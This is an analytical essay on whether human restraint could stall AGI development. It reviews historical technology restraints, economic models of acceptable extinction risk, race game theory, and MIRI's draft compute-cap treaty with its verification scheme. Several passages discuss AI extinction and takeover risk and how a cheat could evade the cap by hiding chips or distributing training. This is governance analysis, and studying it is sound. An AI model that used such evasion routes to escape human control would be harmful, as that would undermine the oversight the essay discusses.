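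Only the restraint on cloning has held around the world for decades without a known breach, and cloning is probably the technology that people wanted least. Nuclear power had by far the largest demonstrated benefits, and each country decided for itself whether to use it. The five cases are good evidence that a government can suppress a technology at home even when the country loses a lot by doing so, but they are much weaker evidence that all the countries able to develop something valuable will give it up.

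### Searches for more cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for cases of restraint more systematically. It covers situations in which somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. This definition is stricter than a human stall of AGI has to meet. It would exclude a government that halted AGI for fear of extinction, because that government would be protecting itself along with everyone else.

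Researchers at AI Impacts find candidate cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing, and then investigate the promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations, including one of nuclear power. It also lists many plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, including airships, genetically modified crops and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

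Another completed case is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and would cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Nobody has deployed it, and opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments. They object partly because nobody has shown that it is safe, which is hard to do without experiments. A small profession helped create the taboo on the subject, and one person was able to weaken it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering increased more than twentyfold within two years.

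The remaining case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, which AI Impacts estimates would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and saved 100,000 to 1 million lives. But the first COVID-19 challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. The restraint was only partial, since researchers around the world had run at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Society also gave up only some speed, because the ordinary trials led to vaccines too.

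AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially where regulators enforce them. Regulators and ethics boards take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to be cautious even when the possible benefits are enormous. Memorable accidents and scandals strengthen the norms. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the disaster at Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated.

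The most serious doubt about all three cases, which AI Impacts itself raises, is whether the people who could have acted stood to gain much themselves. Society would have gained a great deal from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more. The temptation for those who could act may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies and their investors, by contrast, clearly expect to capture much of the value they create.

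Grace considers a wider range of cases and argues that restraint is common. She says that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though these bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also cites delay caused by neglect rather than deliberate restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while roughly 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Grace reasonably concludes from this case that economic forces push technology forward less powerfully than people assume. However, she offers her list as a set of guesses and does not count how often comparable technologies went ahead.

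The largest collection of cases is Maas's preliminary list of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* describes some of them, including a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, an American plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. One case is a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think", which DARPA, the US military's research agency, cancelled in the early 1990s, moving the money to more practical computing.

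Many of these candidates would not count as stalls. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Nobody in either case weighed the technology's benefits and decided against it. The causes of some other cases are open to dispute. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are at least as plausible an explanation.

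Cases of abandoned AI systems also provide little evidence about whether AGI development will stall. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) analyses 91 reported incidents from 2016 to 2025 in which an organisation abandoned an AI system. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 38 of them, and 85% of the systems were already in use when their owners dropped them. But these were individual products, and when a company withdraws a flawed hiring tool, its competitors can still sell theirs.

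### What the lists leave out

Maas argues that lists like his understate how common restraint is. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built, but proposals that never got past planning are barely recorded, if at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so mistake a deliberate choice for a technical failure. Both points are persuasive, so the true number of cases is probably well above 160.

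But to calculate a base rate, we would also need to know how many valuable technologies people feared and then adopted, and nobody has counted them. One example is in vitro fertilisation, which alarmed many people in the 1970s and is now routine. Heninger acknowledges that societies don't ban most technologies or stifle them with regulation. He adds that most technologies are much less frightening than AI, and that the frightening ones often do face bans, which sometimes work. The evidence doesn't support much more precise estimates of how often frightening technologies are banned or how often the bans work.

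The lists are also likely to exaggerate how long restraint lasts. All three of AI Impacts' completed cases continue to the present, and a collection of restraints still in force will contain too many long ones. If societies imposed equal numbers of two-year and 50-year restraints at a steady pace, half of all restraints would last only two years, but 50/52 of those in force at any given moment, or 96%, would be the 50-year kind. Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. That may be true of the pauses people remember, but 50 years is not a safe estimate of how long the next one would last.

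In two cases, the leading country held back a valuable technology and later let it go ahead. In 1974 leading biologists called for a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, and the research went on to support a large industry. American arms-export rules also held back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts. Cryptography is now part of nearly every online payment.

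The table compares the main cases. The figures in dollars and lives come from AI Impacts, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Gain forgone | Visible harm beforehand | Who had to hold back | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | High | Every state | Over 50 years by treaty, with a large Soviet breach |
| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year, and many lives | High after major accidents | Each country for itself | Decades in some countries, never in others |
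| Human cloning | Small | Low | Every country with the expertise | Nearly 30 years |
| Consumer genetic tests | Small | Low | A few companies under one regulator | 4 years |
| Human germline editing | Small so far | Low | Any well-equipped laboratory | Continuing, with a breach in 2018 |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Low | A few large countries | About 50 years since the first proposal |
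| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | High after research scandals | Drug companies and ethics boards | About 50 years, with exceptions |
| Recombinant DNA | Large | Low | A small scientific field | Less than 2 years for the moratorium |
| Private cryptography | Large | Low | Mainly American companies | Until 1996 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for national security | Very high | Every state | Lasting in most countries, absent among the great powers |

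There is little evidence that a technology must cause visible harm before societies hold it back. Governments restricted cloning before anybody had cloned a person, and fear of what might happen was enough to keep geoengineering from being tried outdoors. Rivalry seems to matter more. In the ten cases, rival great powers never all gave up a technology before any of them had it when each expected it to be decisive.

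### Two readings of the record

The more hopeful reading of the record, for anyone who wants a halt, is that people do not inevitably build whatever is profitable. Officials and scientists have repeatedly turned down benefits worth billions of dollars, often without a treaty or the agreement of every country. Even states that distrust one another have shown some restraint. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts chemical weapons, land mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers among the successes of arms control, but warns that even these show its limits. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states have made over a dozen nuclear agreements and have more than 50 years of experience verifying them.

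Heninger also argues that regulation should be better at preventing an invention than at stopping its spread. New inventions tend to come from a few cities in a few countries, and an industry that regulators crush in one place usually does not reappear in another. Copying an existing technology is much easier, since the designs are available and the benefits are clear. By his count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. AGI has not been invented, so on this view it is still at the stage where restraint works best.

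The other reading is that societies did hold back these technologies, but that the cases may not resemble AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours building the means for a global halt, yet concedes that the historical analogies often involve technologies with modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before its development would have to stop. Maas, who is also sympathetic to restraint, similarly concedes that past technologies were easier to abandon when they needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He finds these features weaker or absent in AI.

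Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AGI in stakes and rivalry, and the first attempt to restrain them failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to place atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites historical work that treats the years just after the war as a rare moment when the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up the American monopoly. But the plan would have let the United States keep its knowledge and head start until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept it. Later agreements mostly limited weapons that both sides already had. Those limits can also lapse, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

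The second reading is stronger for a stall that depends on agreement between the United States and China, because the hopeful cases involved so little rivalry over anything as valuable. It is weaker if one country has a long lead, because a domestic restriction might then be enough to delay AGI for years. The American record on nuclear power would then be more relevant than the failure of the Baruch Plan. A forecaster therefore has to judge how many developers are close to the lead before choosing a base rate.

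Heninger also questions how much the size of AGI's benefits should count. Officials have to decide before they have seen those benefits, and the promises may sound to them like the hype around earlier technologies. American officials once expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity, but that expectation did not stop it from being held back. This argument is fair for benefits that are still only promised, but it weakens as AI systems earn more money and do more useful work.

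Visible harm might change governments' choices, as it did for nuclear power. But countries have responded differently to nuclear accidents. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept its reactors running and China continued to build new ones.

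## Do the expected economic gains make a halt unlikely?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 70% and 90% estimates on the expected benefits of AGI. That reasoning combines the question of whether a halt would be worth losing those benefits with the question of whether the people able to stop AGI would do so. Those people might carry on even if a halt would leave everyone better off, or they might halt development that was worth the risk.

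### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. His simplest model has five ingredients:

- *c* is consumption per person, which starts at today's level, *c₀*.
- *g* is the growth rate of consumption while the AI runs. He assumes 10% a year, against about 2% in American history.
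- *δ* is the chance in each year of running the AI that it causes human extinction.
- *T* is the number of years for which society runs it.
- *u(c)* is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*. Being dead counts as zero.

After *T* years, consumption has grown to *c₀e^(gT)* and the chance that humanity is still alive is *e^(−δT)*. Society should choose *T* to make the product of survival and wellbeing as large as possible:

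e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer costs *δ × u(c)*, the added chance of extinction times the wellbeing that would be lost. The gain is *g × c × u′(c)*, where *u′(c)* is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is roughly $40,000. The highest annual risk worth accepting at today's income is therefore *g/v* = 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

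As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar is worth less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, no matter how much people consume. The table gives the best policy when the extinction risk is 1% a year.

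| γ | How long to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the best policy for each of these values of γ is not to run the AI at all. Jones admits that he made up both the 1% and the 2%. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, so we can't use the model to determine whether a halt would be worth it.

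In a second model, he treats AI as a single gamble. Society takes the whole risk at the moment of adoption and, if it survives, grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. If *U₀* is total welfare without AI and *U₁* is total welfare with it, adoption is worthwhile when *(1 − δ) × U₁* exceeds *U₀*. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, total welfare is proportional to 7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*), where *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The 7 is the upper limit on a year's wellbeing consistent with today's value of life. The discount rate, *r*, is 2% a year, which combines 1% for impatience, net of births, and 1% for the chance that any given person dies. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With AI, it grows 10% a year and welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. The highest acceptable risk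 is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 5%.

AI might also lengthen life. If it halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, *r* would fall to 1.5%, welfare would rise to 458 and the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Jones also considers an extreme case, a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Highest acceptable extinction risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
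|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it about sixfold. Longer life is worth so much because it is the same kind of good that extinction takes away, whereas each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. So if γ is 2 or more, the expected economic gains are a poor reason to accept a serious risk of extinction, and the expected health gains are a much better one.

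The judges of the 2023 contest put the risk of existential catastrophe at 5% to 50%. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, so comparing their estimates with the limit is rough. If γ is 2 and lifespans don't increase, even the lowest estimate is just above the limit. If lifespans double, the limit is in the middle of the judges' range.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, cutting the impatience term from 1% to −0.45% lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

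Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people would find the chance of everyone dying much worse. He also leaves out the possibility that safety research during a delay could reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden reported that a pause of some length is the best choice in certain cases.

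### What waiting can achieve

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should take up a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. If the harm appears, which they call a disaster, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. A sector should therefore switch only when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

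immediate gain > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × value of the resulting losses

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is going to happen, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8%. It is best to phase in the technology over about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and over almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

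A better technology can warrant slower adoption, because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This holds only if the damage would exceed the benefit. If the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Larger expected gains alone therefore don't show that stopping is less sensible.

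Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not it uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using AI, waiting is worth less. They also study adoption, and research could continue while adoption was slow. But transformative AGI has to work at scale by 2043, so a rollout lasting 40 years could miss that date even if nobody stopped research.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes close to the opposite conclusion by counting the deaths that AI might prevent. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when:

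(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the assumed medical breakthrough. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows the risk to fall while people wait. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *s* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

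(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and need not be long if it is very fast. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a pause of that length would not delay transformative AGI past 2043.

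These results cover only people who are already alive. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and says that a full judgement would have to consider other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65. If he is right about the danger, acceleration would be bad even for many of the older people it is supposed to help.

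The models therefore give only conditional support to the 70%, and even less to the 90%. An early AGI that cared about people and expected a 10% chance of extinction could use Jones's model to recommend either continuing or stopping. Its advice would depend on γ and on whether it expected the next generation of AI to lengthen human life.

### Who gains and who bears the risk?

No single planner will weigh humanity's gains against its losses. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies deciding for themselves adopt the technology too early, because they use the same rule as society but count only the part of the damage that they would suffer. They may also adopt it first in the wrong places, since AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

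Companies have a large financial incentive to develop AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) puts annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. He writes that companies could capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing paid labour. Even 1% of that output would be $1 trillion a year.

Executives and officials would die in an extinction too, and the rich have the most to lose. With γ at 2, a person who consumes ten times the American average should accept an extinction risk of only about 0.14% a year in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes half the average should accept 4%. On Jones's account, the people who run AI companies ought to be unusually cautious. If they are not, they may think the risk is tiny, hope for longer lives or more power, or believe that somebody else will build AGI anyway.

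A decision-maker may also ignore future generations. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage some developers to go ahead sooner, leaving the total risk no lower.

By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, ill or poor gain most from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable have less reason to hurry. He describes how this could make a short pause permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each group will put off the launch and leave the decision to successors who feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or an international body controlled the decision.

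### A race in which both sides would rather stop

Competition can keep development going even if every competitor would prefer a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B can each halt or continue. If only one continues and there is no catastrophe, it gains 20 points and the other loses 30 because it is at its rival's mercy. If both continue and there is no catastrophe, each gains 5. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if one country continues and 10% if both do, because racing leaves less time for safety work. The table gives the average results.

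| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −33.5, B: 14 |
| **A continues** | A: 14, B: −33.5 | A: −5.5, B: −5.5 |

These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by continuing whether B halts (14 instead of 0) or continues (−5.5 instead of −33.5). B reasons the same way, so both continue and end up with −5.5, although both would have preferred the joint halt.

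The perceived risk can change a country's best choice, but only if it is high enough. Suppose both countries agree on the risk and it always doubles when both race.

| Risk if one country continues | Best choice if the rival halts | Best choice if the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Continue | Continue |
| 17% to 25% | Halt | Continue |
| Above 25% | Halt | Halt |

In the middle row, each country wants to do whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. At a risk of 20%, a country should halt only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will halt too. Disagreement makes a joint halt harder, because one unconvinced leader is enough to keep both programmes going. If A thinks the risk is 5% and B thinks it is 20%, A will continue whatever B does, and B, knowing this, will continue too.

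In the stag hunt, verification gives each side the confidence to halt. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence alone would only tempt a country to cheat, so verification has to make cheating worse for it than halting. Suppose A cheats during a joint halt and B resumes its own programme if it finds out in time. At the original 5% risk, A gets −5.5 if B catches it and 14 if B does not, so cheating is worse for A than halting once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 72%. Even countries that think the risk is fairly low could therefore keep to a joint halt if inspections are good enough.

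Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the real situation is closer to a stag hunt. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They then revise these payoffs in three steps.

First, they lower the payoff of a joint race to 1, because solving alignment would remove only some of the dangers. People could still misuse an obedient AGI, a country might start a war to stop its rival from getting one, and competition might lead people to hand more and more power to machines. Racing also undermines safety research, since tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a system fails them. But even with the lower payoff, racing is still each side's best choice.

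The second revision lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3. Proponents of a race expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this probably requires a long lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the leading country might lose control of them and win nothing.

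Finally, they raise the payoff of joint restraint to 5, since countries that cooperate could also share safety techniques and reduce the danger of war. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They warn that only the order of the payoffs means much, so the one-in-three threshold is only illustrative.

They also argue that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a country that races gives its rivals a reason to race too. Writing in 2025, they thought governments were not yet in a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between leading countries. That assessment could soon be out of date.

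The argument is a good answer to the claim that racing serves a country's interests whatever the risks. It is weaker evidence about what countries will do, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they do not estimate how likely cooperation is. A government that doubts the risk, or expects a decisive advantage from winning, would still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

Companies face the same game, but a government can change the rules for every company in its jurisdiction. Without such rules, a company can stop only until its competitors catch up. Bostrom favours this kind of pause because it needs no new authority to enforce and ends on its own. But he estimates that whoever is ahead now leads by only a few months. A pause that short would rarely count as a stall.

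### Five reasons to doubt that governments will act

James Pethokoukis, a commentator who favours faster AI progress, published *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* in July 2026. He begins with five reasons why he had been deeply sceptical that government would delay AI much:

1. He had followed earlier efforts to regulate social media.
2. The economic and other benefits of AI give people an incentive to continue.
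3. Washington is politically polarised.
4. He doubts that the Trump administration could manage a major governance effort.
5. China is an economic competitor and a threat to national security.

Despite these reasons, the headline allows that a slowdown might happen after all, partly because of prices on prediction markets.

Social media is a fair example of a profitable American technology that spread faster than the rules for it, but it is a single case, and regulation slowed the spread of nuclear power. Critics of social media also had to seek limits on something voters already used every day, whereas a government could restrict AGI before anyone had it.

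Polarisation makes it hard to pass a new law, but development might stall without one, as American nuclear power did. Polarisation could also make a restriction hard to repeal.

The doubt about the Trump administration matters a great deal to someone who expects AGI by 2028, but much less for a deadline of 2043, because the administration's term ends in January 2029 and three more presidential terms will end before 2043.

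The remaining two arguments, the benefits and rivalry with China, are the strongest of the five and reinforce each other. A government that fears its rival has a reason to continue even when it thinks the gains are not worth the risk. If it also expects large gains, it has little reason to look hard for an agreement. But the rivalry argument depends on what each government believes about the danger and about the other's conduct, and an accident could change both governments' minds at once.

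All five reasons are mainly about what the American government will choose to do. They don't rule out a stall that another country causes by cutting off supplies or attacking data centres.

### Could narrower AI supply the benefits?

Aguirre disputes the economic argument's assumption that people must build AGI to get most of what they want from AI. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes that governments prevent developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, such as a system that is extremely capable at designing drugs but cannot pursue its own goals across every field. He expects such tools to transform medicine and speed up science while people stay in control.

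If he is right, Jones's model should compare AGI with a world that already has good tools. Suppose that both would halve the death rate, but AGI would bring 10% growth, while tools would bring 5% growth with no risk of extinction. With γ at 2, welfare would be about 451 with tools and 458 with AGI, so the highest extinction risk worth accepting for AGI would be about 1.5%, instead of 29%.

The result depends mostly on medicine. If tools achieved only half the reduction in deaths, the acceptable risk would be 16%. If they raised growth to 5% but saved no lives, it would be 27%, almost as high as without tools. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would make a long wait for superintelligence more attractive. But he doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients all over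 the world.

A government might favour narrower AI as a compromise, since it could restrict AGI and still promise voters new medicines and higher incomes. Defence ministries would be harder to persuade if they thought a rival's AGI could defeat their narrower systems. Keeping AI narrow is also hard, because a tool usually becomes more useful as it does more kinds of work with less supervision, and these improvements bring it closer to AGI.

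The companies have another reason to resist. When a tool helps an expert, the customer still has to pay the expert, and Aguirre himself says that the companies' main goal is to replace human workers. Tools might give the public most of what it hopes to get from AGI without giving investors the largest part of the return they expect.

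## Could a halt hold long enough to matter?

A government that overrules its AI companies can stop only the developers within its reach. Whether that stalls AGI development depends on who can continue elsewhere and how long the halt lasts.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty, with commentary, that sets out a detailed plan for a worldwide halt. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, wrote it. Their target is superintelligence, but their halt would also delay AGI, because they propose stopping before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

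### How a worldwide halt would work

The treaty relies on a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation developers may use to train an AI system. The treaty counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and measures groups of chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
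| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Developers had already passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when the MIRI team proposed it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 50 to 100 models were above the limit by the middle of 2025. People could keep using these models, which would preserve some of AI's economic benefits. The proposal sets a separate limit on further training because many of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and governments can't take the copies back.

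The United States and China would run the treaty together. Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to disclose its code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list.

Inspectors would also check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so linking them with slow cables could prevent training without stopping ordinary use. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. The MIRI team thought that secure monitoring devices built into chips were two to five years away, so the treaty would depend at first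 on people at the site.

How much a cheat could do depends on the number of chips. The table gives the MIRI team's estimates.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily governments could find them | Deadline for registering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Fairly easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | With difficulty | Day 100 |
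| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty | Year 2 |

The deadlines come from the plan's appendix. The draft treaty itself gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, which seems optimistic because the smallest ones are hard to find.

Governments would also ban research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. The MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

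Members would not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and would face the same measures if it resumed development.

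### How fast a compute cap weakens

A compute cap becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less computation. Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, and that the cap is *M* times below the level at which models become dangerous. The cap then holds for:

years = log M / log r

The MIRI team assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers could reach dangerous capability under a cap set 100 times below today's dangerous level in about 4.2 years, or about 2.6 years if the fall is sixfold. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so the margin of 100 is only illustrative. Making the cap ten times stricter would add 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

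The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, or about ninefold for the models with the most efficient algorithms. Ho now guesses tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), but his figure includes the training that developers give a model after its initial training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16-fold to 60-fold in recent data and predicts about 20-fold for the following year. Gundlach's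 estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is much lower, at only 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | How long a 100-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 4.7 years (2.5 to 7.9) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
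| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

The ranges for the last two are 80% intervals and may still be too narrow. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He says one of his own papers may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine, because it assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

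The estimates also measure different things. Gundlach's leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI's measures how quickly developers can match what a larger model has already done, for example by training a small model on the large one's outputs. If a cap works, nobody has built the dangerous model, so developers have no such outputs to copy, and the 20-fold rate is probably too high for this purpose.

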